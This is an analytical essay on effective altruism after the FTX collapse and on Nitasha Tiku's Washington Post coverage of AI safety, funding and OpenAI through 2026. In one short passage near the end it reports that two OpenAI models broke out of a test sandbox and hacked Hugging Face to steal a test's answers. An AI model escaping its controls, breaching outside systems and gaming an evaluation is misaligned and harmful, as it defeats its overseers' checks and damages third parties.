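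Bankman-Fried plainly had believed in effective altruism. MacAskill told Clearer Thinking that if Bankman-Fried had been faking his belief since his student days, it was "the most wild long con ever". Robinson's stronger point is that the fraud broke rules that most effective altruists accept. Cotton-Barratt complained that the piece ignored the real possibility that a misguided reading of effective altruism had helped inspire Bankman-Fried's errors.

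Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected instead to Robinson's use of the Mintz investigation as an example of reflection and institutional reform after the collapse. In the comments on a media notice by Emma_2 (2024), *Recent and upcoming media related to EA*, Habryka replied that the investigation's main purpose was to clear the organisation's name, and that it had got in the way of reflection. MacAskill later confirmed much of the second charge. He had a post about FTX ready in March 2023, but as he remembers it, Mintz said that publishing the draft would bring the firm close to considering resignation, and he stayed silent for another year.

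Cotton-Barratt defended the investigation. He argued that it was meant to give people inside and outside EA good reason for trust, because a group with something to hide would have found an outside inquiry much riskier. But he agreed that Robinson's article was "a puff piece and slightly disingenuous".

Habryka went too far when he called real reform "almost completely absent". Effective Ventures had tightened its checks on donors and strengthened its legal staff, and it was splitting up so that its projects would have their own boards. The Charity Commission confirmed that the UK charity had improved its finances and policies. But Habryka's deeper worry was that none of these changes would help an outsider tell whether another Bankman-Fried was emerging, and Robinson's side offered little in response.

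Ryan Carey, another forum member, argued that EA had contributed to the fraud through its people, money, ideology and publicity. On publicity, he made nearly the same point as Tiku, writing that Bankman-Fried's philosophy of giving and supposed frugality "served as cover for his unethical nature". The argument over ideology continues. *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* (Beck, 2026) reviews a book by David Morris that blames EA's willingness to let ends justify means.

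### Where the money went

The Future Fund gave more than $160 million to EA causes in under nine months, according to TIME. That is over 60% of what Open Philanthropy had ever spent on AI risk, although the Future Fund's total also covered other subjects. About $33 million went to organisations connected to MacAskill: $17.9 million to Longview Philanthropy, $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $1.2 million to the Global Priorities Institute.

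The British and American arms of Effective Ventures paid the FTX estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The British share was about $4.2 million. All of the money came either from FTX or from donors who had agreed to its use for the settlement.

FTX's money in the AI company Anthropic, by contrast, was an investment of about $500 million, so the shares belonged to the bankrupt estate. The estate sold them in 2024 for roughly $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying creditors. Bankman-Fried had made a profitable investment with money that wasn't his to invest, and AI safety charities got none of the profit. The estate no longer held any shares when Anthropic listed in November 2026.

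Other people close to EA kept their ties to Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Karnofsky, who is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, joined the staff in 2025. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had promised to match them.

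A stock market listing makes such pledges much easier to carry out. If employees gave away $2 billion and only a tenth of it went to AI safety, that would exceed everything the Future Fund gave to all its causes. But donors may not fulfill their pledges, as Bankman-Fried did not fulfill his to give away 99% of his fortune, and a general promise to give doesn't specify which causes will benefit. If AI safety groups come to rely on this money, their budgets will rise and fall with the share price of a company whose conduct some of them may have to judge.

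### What surveys found

Most of the survey evidence on EA's reputation is not independent, because it comes from Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement. The group does publish its methods and some unflattering results.

*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West, 2023) reported that effective altruists' satisfaction with the movement had dropped by half a point to a point on a ten-point scale by December 2022. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in EA's public figures or leaders. Of the 951 members who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. Satisfaction had not recovered a year later. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) put the average at 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 measured just after the crisis.

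The public barely noticed EA's connection to FTX. Of 233 American students in one survey who had encountered EA, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what EA was or where they had heard of it. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, which rechecks a YouGov poll, puts actual awareness among US adults at 3%, or about 1% on a stricter test. That was roughly in line with a poll from May 2022, before FTX collapsed.

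The largest recent survey supports the same conclusion. *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025) polled about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. Twelve per cent said they had heard of EA, but 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had invented. Only 1–2% could give a passable explanation of EA. Among those who could, 65–70% had a positive view of it and 20–28% a negative one.

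People who knew about FTX rated EA more than a point lower on average than those who didn't (4.4 against 5.6 on the strict test of awareness). The gap may well be real, but it is based on only about 55 to 110 people (1–2% of 5,600). It also doesn't establish that FTX turned supporters into critics, because some of the people who knew about FTX may have heard of EA only through the scandal.

These polls provide little evidence about the audiences that matter most to the movement. EA recruits from a few universities and from the technology industry, and its AI safety groups need machine learning researchers and officials to listen to them. A commenter on West's post suspected that such people, who had heard of EA but did not belong to it, thought much worse of it than the public did. West knew of no plans to survey them. He had heard that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, but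 he guessed that effective altruists in policy were overestimating how much outsiders cared.

### The 2026 dispute

In 2026 top officials in Washington began a campaign against effective altruism over AI, which *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes. In mid-September the Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused EA of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

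The Trump administration opposes new AI regulation because it fears that regulation would help China and unsettle a stock market lifted by AI companies. Many advocates of regulation worry about human extinction, and many of those have links to EA. Nolan and Forlini see the attacks on EA as an attempt to discredit a widespread fear by associating it with an unpopular group. EA is a convenient target because its members are mostly male, white, highly educated and left-leaning, according to a 2024 survey. Republicans were already less receptive to EA than Democrats were. Among people who had not heard of it, 50% of Republicans and 67% of Democrats responded well to a short description in the 2025 Pulse survey.

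It's unclear whether the campaign is working. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Very few of them could have got the idea from EA if only 1–2% of Americans can say what EA is.

The opposite charge, that EA is too close to the AI companies, has more evidence behind it. Many effective altruists work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They generally say they want to make a dangerous technology safer, and a safety researcher would struggle to study the most advanced systems without access to them. But Bankman-Fried's friends also believed that a company run by people with good values deserved extra trust.

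In 2024 MacAskill wrote that "good people" at the top don't make up for weak governance, and that he had AI companies particularly in mind. He said he would rather have known that FTX had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer than have heard more opinions of Bankman-Fried's character. He also urged people who believed in EA's ideas to defend them, even when the criticism was unfair. A commenter under the same post was less confident that the movement had learned its lesson. MacAskill had repeated, without much scepticism, Bankman-Fried's old plan to fix Twitter with a blockchain. The commenter took this as a sign that EA had trouble seeing through hype at a time when it was dealing with AI companies that had strong reasons to produce it.

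## Tiku's AI safety reporting from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT thirteen days after Tiku's article on EA came out. By the following April, reporters were asking President Biden whether AI was dangerous. "It remains to be seen," he said. "Could be." A story about a charity scandal had become part of an argument over what the AI industry should do. Tiku kept asking who funded which ideas. Over the next three years, though, she wrote less about the people who feared advanced AI and relied on them more as sources.

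### Four camps

Tiku's April 2023 article "Doomsday to utopia: Meet AI's rival factions" was a guide for bewildered readers. She sorted Silicon Valley's views into four camps, one devoted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as a human. In late March, Elon Musk and others had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on "human-competitive" AI. Yudkowsky had gone further in Time, calling for a worldwide shutdown, with airstrikes on foreign data centres if necessary. The Post ran the original article under Tiku's name; ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) is a reprint without a byline.

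| Camp | What its members argue | Backers Tiku names | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Researchers must make AI follow its programmers' intentions and stop it from seeking power | Open Philanthropy, and the FTX Future Fund until FTX failed | Staff at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic; a close network that produces widely shared studies |
| AGI believers | AGI would do so much good that society shouldn't give it up | OpenAI, DeepMind, and wealthy investors such as Musk | The heads of Microsoft and Google now discuss AGI in interviews |
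| AI doomers | A sufficiently powerful AI will wipe out human life | Thiel ($1.6 million to MIRI), Open Philanthropy (about $14.8 million) and Buterin | Yudkowsky's ideas reached the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and OpenAI's Sam Altman raised his profile |
| AI ethicists | AI already does harm, and talk of an apocalypse helps companies sell it | No donors; Gebru and other researchers appear as leading voices | Tech firms were laying off ethics teams, but policymakers were listening |

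Tiku acknowledges that the camps overlap, and their patrons do too. Thiel funded MIRI, and Yudkowsky then introduced him to DeepMind. Musk invested in DeepMind and brought the idea of AGI to OpenAI's other founders. He was also the biggest donor to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which hosted the letter calling for a pause. In November 2022, Tiku wrote that billionaires' money was drawing EA towards the fear of AI. In her April guide, some of the same men also pay for the technology that EA's members feared. This fuller account of the money is harder to use as a criticism of EA alone.

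Tiku also traced how one statistic spread beyond the AI safety network. In 2022, a group called AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control AI would end humanity, and the median answer was 10%. Four EA-affiliated organisations, including FLI, had supported AI Impacts. Tristan Harris, a campaigner known for warning about social media, then cited the survey prominently. Readers deserve to know who supported AI Impacts, although that support doesn't make the researchers' answers wrong.

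Tiku promised in the guide to explain the factions' financial incentives, but she named no donors for the ethicists, so readers can't use it to examine the incentives of Gebru's allies as they can those of the other factions. The text on ITPro Today also places FTX's bankruptcy after the indictment of Bankman-Fried and other executives, but prosecutors charged him in December 2022, a month after the bankruptcy.

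### The Stanford students

In "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", Tiku again covered EA's spending on its own growth, this time at a single university. Lizka (2023) shared the article on the EA Forum on 5 July in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, which named Tiku as the author. The Anchorage Daily News also carries the full text.

According to Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016, when the subject offered little money or status, and set out to train young people who would join the top companies and push for change from within. By 2023 AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, many of them led by students on Open Philanthropy's new fellowship. Elsewhere in the article Tiku refers to "dozens" of clubs around the country, which is hard to reconcile with about 20 campuses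 across two continents. The clubs taught machine learning and helped members find jobs at AI start-ups or safety non-profits.

Gabriel Mukobi, who was 23, ran the Stanford AI Alignment group. He had cared mostly about farm animals when he joined the university's EA club, and at first he found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. Rapid progress in AI changed his mind. In the summer of 2022 he announced the group with a drawing of a tree, in which a broad mass of students was the soil and the most promising would rise through the trunk. His emails to student mailing lists offered free boba tea and a seminar that counted for course credit. He mentioned human extinction in them but neither EA nor longtermism. By the time Tiku wrote about the group, about 100 students had completed its discussion courses.

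Mukobi's plan said the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" to protect its reputation. A student club can invite whomever it likes, and he had made the plan public, but a field that keeps its recruits away from sceptical experts will find it hard to learn when it is wrong. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades, raised the same problem with the movement's online forums, where authors revised their papers in response to readers' comments. He said this kind of peer review left the academic world "cut out".

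Edwards is the main sceptic in the article. In 2018 he and the epidemiologist Steve Luby began developing a freshman class on preventing human extinction. He expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some preferred to discuss machines that outsmart humanity. He thought an AI takeover of the world's computers was "not happening", because too many people would remain in the loop for another 20 or 30 years. Yet he and Luby had accepted more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Kemp and Cremer had complained that funders selected for ideas they already liked, but in this case Open Philanthropy funded someone who doubted its central concern.

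By the summer of 2023, Luby had reordered his AI lessons to emphasize imminent risks, and he said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. Edwards still ranked climate change above AI, but after ChatGPT and later models, he thought AI safety deserved some attention. He was pleased that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach alignment in what he called "a regular Stanford class". This partly addresses his own complaint, because it brings the subject back under the university's control.

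Gebru was unconvinced. "The conversation is just hijacked," she told Tiku. She argued that lawmakers and journalists who are busy with rogue AI have less time for biased mortgage software or for artists whose work companies take without payment. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that the present harms and the feared ones both come from systems that don't behave as their programmers intended. That is true of some bias but not of the artists' case, because a company that copies their pictures to train a model is doing what it meant to do. Neither Levine nor Gebru had measured whether concern about extinction crowds out other concerns.

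### Open Philanthropy's figures

MacAskill and Bankman-Fried had not answered the Post's questions in 2022. Open Philanthropy did talk to Tiku. Aaron Gertler, who worked there, thanked her in the forum thread for letting the organisation respond to several points before publication, then added caveats to her numbers.

Tiku had written that Open Philanthropy had put nearly half a billion dollars into a "pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI. The figure is probably close to the sum of two totals she had published in November 2022, $255.8 million for AI risk and $234 million for community growth, which come to $489.8 million. Gertler accepted it as a fair total for eight years of spending on AI, if one counts EA and existential risk work as partly about AI. But he added that less than 5% had gone to student groups, courses and the like, which is under $25 million, or roughly $3 million a year.

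Tiku's sentence isn't false, because a talent pipeline can include research grants and prizes, and she listed both. But her article is about undergraduates, so most readers will take the half billion as the cost of recruiting them, a figure at least 20 times too high.

Her figures for individual students need similar care. A leader could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance, and a group could have up to $100,000 for its expenses. Gertler explained that the $80,000 was prorated. It applied to someone who took a gap year to organise full-time in an expensive city, and most grants were much smaller. One American organiser's typical budget came to about $7,500 a year: $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for a retreat. The $100,000 maximum is about 13 times that. Tiku's wording, "as much as", was accurate, but including a typical figure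 would have been more informative.

Forum members disagreed about the article's tone. Nathan Young called it "within tolerance" and even fairly supportive, with nothing egregiously unfair. Jeff Kaufman thought Tiku had tried to get the facts right but had leaned against her subjects, and he put the tone at about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive. He pointed to the article's descriptions of Silicon Valley as "enthralled" and the forums as full of "dorm-room musings", and to its suggestion that caring about AI meant caring less about everything else. He also said Tiku had brought in an old racist message by Bostrom that had little to do with Stanford, and had mentioned Karnofsky's family ties to Anthropic beside a blog post written before the company existed.

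Kaufman is right about the blog post. The Bostrom passage is easier to defend, because Mukobi's group stopped giving away copies of *Superintelligence* after the message surfaced, which is news about a campus club. Kaufman also conceded that the article ended well for the movement, with Luby persuaded and Edwards partly persuaded. He thought Tiku mostly wanted controversy.

His main complaint was that Tiku called the threat from superhuman AI "purely hypothetical". He pointed out that everything that might wipe out humanity is hypothetical, including the dangers that Edwards took seriously. In 2023 there was still a difference, because nuclear weapons existed and AI as capable as a person did not. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a locked-down test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a test, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts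 say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). The incident was a long way from extinction, but it means that AI escaping its owners' controls to pursue a petty goal is no longer purely hypothetical.

### The OpenAI board

On Friday 17 November 2023, exactly a year after Tiku's article on EA, OpenAI's board fired Altman on a video call. De Vynck, Tiku and Verma (2023) published *Sam Altman's ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* the next day. People familiar with the matter told them that Altman's push to sell products had conflicted with the safety concerns of Ilya Sutskever, the chief researcher and a fellow director.

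The directors' backgrounds mattered because OpenAI's non-profit board governed the profit-making company and could dismiss its chief executive. Microsoft had invested billions but had no seat, and independent directors held no shares. Two of the four directors who removed Altman worked for think tanks that Open Philanthropy supported: Helen Toner at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and Tasha McCauley at Rand. Toner held the seat that had been Karnofsky's until 2021. Open Philanthropy had obtained it with $30 million, and Karnofsky left after Dario and Daniela Amodei quit OpenAI to start Anthropic. The family connection that Kaufman had found gratuitous in July was plainly relevant here, because it linked an OpenAI funder to an OpenAI competitor.

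De Vynck and colleagues never named EA in the report. They wrote only that Toner had spoken at conferences for "a philanthropic movement closely tied to AI safety", so most readers would miss a link that Tiku had spent a year documenting.

The link is real, but it doesn't explain the firing. Toner and McCauley had two of the board's six votes. They also needed Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, and the reporters didn't tie either man to Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's chief operating officer also denied in a memo that the decision had to do with safety practices and blamed a "breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. But he said the firing had surprised him, so his memo isn't conclusive either.

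The Post's December report on staff complaints pointed to another cause of Altman's firing. A few senior leaders had told the board that autumn that Altman was psychologically abusive and had created chaos and delays. Verma and Tiku later wrote in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology's dangers* that these leaders had also feared retaliation from him. Directors unconcerned about AI causing human extinction might also have acted on such complaints. Altman was back in charge by the time the December report appeared, and in March 2024 a law firm's review, of which OpenAI published only a summary, cleared the way for him to rejoin the board.

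Toner gave her own reasons in a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the directors could hardly tell whether those processes worked. If she was right, the dispute over Altman's honesty was also about safety, because a board responsible for keeping a technology safe needs accurate information, whatever its members think about the far future.

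### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

In June 2024 Verma and Tiku covered an open letter from 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The signatories warned of inequality, misinformation and autonomous systems that could kill many people. They argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to resist oversight. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report crimes, would not cover most of the risks that concerned them because those risks were not yet regulated.

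They asked the companies for four commitments:

- to drop agreements that forbid criticism of risks
- to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns
- to support a culture of criticism
- to refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed

A reader can support all four without having an opinion on longtermism. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he had lost hope that the company would act responsibly. OpenAI's spokeswoman agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial".

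The following month, Tiku co-wrote a story with Verma and Cat Zakrzewski about a complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the blog Learning Ecosystems, which excerpted the story, whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements illegally stopped staff from warning regulators. Because a regulator can read a contract and decide whether it is lawful, the complaint was much easier to test than most of the claims in Tiku's earlier reporting, such as those about deflected scrutiny in 2022 or machines that might end humanity in 2023.

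Another Post investigation that July covered the safety tests for GPT-4o, the model OpenAI released in May 2024. The Sun Journal reprint has no byline, so it is uncertain whether Tiku worked on it, but it belongs to the same group of stories. OpenAI had promised the White House rigorous testing. Three people familiar with the matter said the safety team felt pressured to finish a new set of tests for catastrophic risks by the launch date the company's leaders had set. The company sent invitations to the launch party before testing began. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

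A representative of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, gave a milder account. The tests took one week, which he considered enough, but he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team was rethinking its approach. The company had agreed to release an earlier version of the model if the results were alarming. He and the critics agreed on nearly all the facts but disagreed about whether a week was enough. Many of the dismayed employees had expected GPT-4o to pass.

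This coverage hardly mentioned EA anymore. Verma and Tiku introduce Toner only as a former OpenAI director, seven months after Tiku had helped trace her ties to Open Philanthropy. The GPT-4o story attributes fear of human extinction to an unnamed "influential faction" in AI. The omission makes sense in stories about contracts and test schedules, where it matters little who first interested an engineer in AI safety. But it deprives readers of context, because some of these worries had spread through the network Tiku described in 2022 and 2023.

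By this time EA no longer organised the people warning about AI as it had organised the campus clubs. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most respected researchers in AI, endorsed the employees' letter. Russell, whom the April 2023 guide had listed among the people Yudkowsky influenced, also endorsed it. EA's donors had helped build the AI safety field and train its recruits, but the staff in these stories were reacting to what they had seen at work.

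### The argument changes hands

Opponents of AI safety appeared only briefly in Tiku's 2023 articles. The Stanford piece named the investor Marc Andreessen among those who thought that hyping fears about AI safety would slow the technology down. Two years later David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the history of EA's funding as a line of attack. Fortune (2025) reported that November that Sacks blamed the public's distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA billionaires, with Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz among its funders.

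Sacks's charge resembles Tiku's reporting but goes well beyond it. She had shown that rich donors paid for research, clubs and careers. He inferred that they had manufactured the public's mistrust, but people could worry about their jobs or privacy without any donor's influence. He also named Bankman-Fried as a funder, although Bankman-Fried's fund had collapsed three years earlier.

Money still shapes the message in places. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that FLI had funded 30 projects by online creators since starting a media programme the year before, and that its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Some of the creators posted mostly about other subjects and did not necessarily share the movement's worst fears. Viewers should know when a safety group has paid for a video. Meanwhile, political committees with money from Meta, OpenAI and tech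 figures allied with Trump were attacking the same groups as "doomers".

Tiku had left the Post by the time the Inquirer's story appeared. The Post laid her off on Wednesday 4 February 2026, as Roush reported that day. It cut nearly half of its newsroom that month, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (2026), after at first acknowledging cuts of a third. Tiku, who had reported on how effective altruism's money went into AI, was laid off before the Department of War began attacking the movement by name.
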